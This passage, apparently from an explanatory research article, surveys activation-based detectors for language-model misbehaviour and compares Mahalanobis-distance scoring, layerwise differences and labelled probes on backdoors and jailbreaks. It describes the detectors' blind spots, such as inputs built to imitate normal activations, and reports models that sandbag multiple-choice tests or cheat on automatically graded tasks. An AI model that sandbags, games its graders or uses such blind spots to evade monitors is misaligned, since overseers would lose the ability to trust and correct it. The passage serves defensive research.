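The distance helps with every failure and raises the average over the seven from 31% to 38%. (The paper's averages, 38.8% and 44.8%, also include a set of familiar failures.) In another model family, a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters and the best combination of detectors matched or beat a classifier about 20 times larger used alone. But almost all of the insecure code and tool deception still went undetected. Feng and colleagues suggest that a classifier's activations can lose distinctions that did not matter in its training data, in which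 case distance cannot recover them.

### Changes between layers

Another approach scores how the state changes from one layer to the next. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) computes δ = h′ − h, the difference between the last prompt token's states at successive layers. It scores δ with a diagonal Mahalanobis distance, √Σⱼ((δⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ)², where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of δⱼ over 200 clean prompts. A second Mahalanobis distance combines the scores of all layers into one number before the model produces any output.

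Differences between layers can reveal unusual updates that are hard to detect in the residual stream itself. If an entry of the stream has a standard deviation of 10 and a layer's update to it has a standard deviation of 0.5, an unusual update of 3 moves the state by only 0.3 standard deviations but the difference by 6. However, scoring each entry separately ignores correlations between entries. Suppose two entries each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.99. The changes (1, 1) and (1, −1) both score 1.41, whereas the full Mahalanobis distance is 1.0 for the first and 14.1 for the second. With 200 examples and thousands of entries, Min and colleagues could not have estimated the full covariance matrix reliably.

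Min and colleagues tested the method on four models with seven kinds of backdoor, in which a hidden trigger in the prompt sets off behaviour that an attacker has trained into the model. On average, the detector missed 0.7 to 4.2% of attacks, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged 12 to 16% of clean prompts, above the target of 10%. One possible reason is that they set the threshold on the same 200 prompts they used to calculate the means and standard deviations, which makes those prompts look slightly more normal than new ones.

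The detector caught 92 to 100% of one type of role-play jailbreak, but as few as 62% of a softer type. A detector trained on labelled attacks had a higher average AUROC on jailbreaks, by 0.16 in Llama 3 8B and 0.03 in Qwen2.5 14B, but it took at least 65 times as much computation per prompt.

### Unusual but harmless

All of these scores measure how rare a state is, and most rare inputs are harmless. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the classifier alone flagged none of them, but the version that also used Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian cut this false-positive rate to 7.6% without reducing the share of failures caught.

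A few examples can have this effect because the Mahalanobis distance depends on squared deviations. Suppose 40,000 normal states have a variance of 1 in some direction, and 20 new ones lie 100 units out. Adding them raises the variance to about 6, which cuts their distance from 100 to about 41. But any harmful input in the same direction also becomes less unusual.

Chen and colleagues found the same problem with two harmless datasets that their safe examples did not cover. At a threshold that gave 5% false alarms on familiar inputs, one of their detectors flagged between 12% and 92% of the new inputs, depending on the model. Rescaling the scores separately for each cluster reduced this to 4% or less. But the rescaling used 1% of the new harmless data and 1% of the harmful data (about 3,000 labelled harmful examples), so the detector now required labels.

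What counts as unusual also depends on the setting. Min and colleagues hid malicious code in material that a model had to process. The detector flagged every case when the code was hidden in emails, but only 43% of cases in Llama 3 when it was hidden among questions about code, where code is normal.

### Harmful but ordinary

The opposite error, missing an attack, is harder to fix because no threshold can separate overlapping states. For two of Min and colleagues' backdoored models, about 77% of attacks went undetected. These models had started to show the planted behaviour on clean prompts too, so prompts with and without the trigger produced similar states. Min and colleagues excluded both models from the averages above. Including them raises the share of missed attacks from 4.2% to 9.4% in Llama 3 and from 1.3% to 6.8% in Qwen2.5 14B.

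An attacker can also design inputs that cause harm while imitating normal activation patterns, as Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) note in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. Instead of examining activations, their method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each input rises and falls. If a new input relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted inputs, its loss should rise and fall with theirs. The method detected backdoors in language models with an AUROC of at least 0.98, even in models whose backdoors escaped activation-based detectors.

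Distance from a model's own normal states also fails to reveal misbehaviour that is normal for that model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives the example of a Gemma 2 model that deliberately does badly on multiple-choice tests unless the prompt contains a trigger. The paper's method aligns two models on harmless data, then scores the mismatch between them, and it flagged ordinary multiple-choice questions. In a model that had learned to cheat on automatically graded tasks, prompts that mention automatic grading scored highest. But that model's extra training was almost entirely on such tasks, so the mismatch may only show where training had changed the model.

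Inputs that look ordinary one at a time can be unusual as a group. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes testing whether a batch of hidden states differs from an attack-free reference. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are attacks that shift the state by one standard deviation in some direction. Hardly any would stand out alone, but the batch average moves by 0.1 standard deviations, which is about three times its standard error. The direction is unknown in practice, so a real test would need a larger shift or batch.

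### Do labelled probes do better?

Probes clearly outperform distance measures when the labelled examples resemble the later inputs, as in Chen and colleagues' comparison. In *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on hidden states labelled normal or abnormal. Average accuracy was 97% for jailbreaks and 92% for backdoors but only 83% for hallucinations, where the prompts may be ordinary.

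Failures that a probe's labels do not cover are a harder test. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* reports that probes trained to recognise 18 signs of misaligned thinking reached an AUROC of 0.935 on unfamiliar benchmarks and raised few false alarms on ordinary conversations. By contrast, Feng and colleagues' classifier, trained on labelled conversations, caught none of the insecure code.

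Training a probe on labels for the wrong concept may work worse than using no labels. Anthropic reported in 2024 that a simple probe could detect when a model with a planted backdoor was about to misbehave. The probe was built from the model's states when it answered "yes" or "no" to whether it was doing something dangerous. Johnston and colleagues tried a similar probe, trained on common misconceptions and correct statements, on their quirky Mistral model. Its average AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.82 for the Mahalanobis distance, which used no labelled anomalies.
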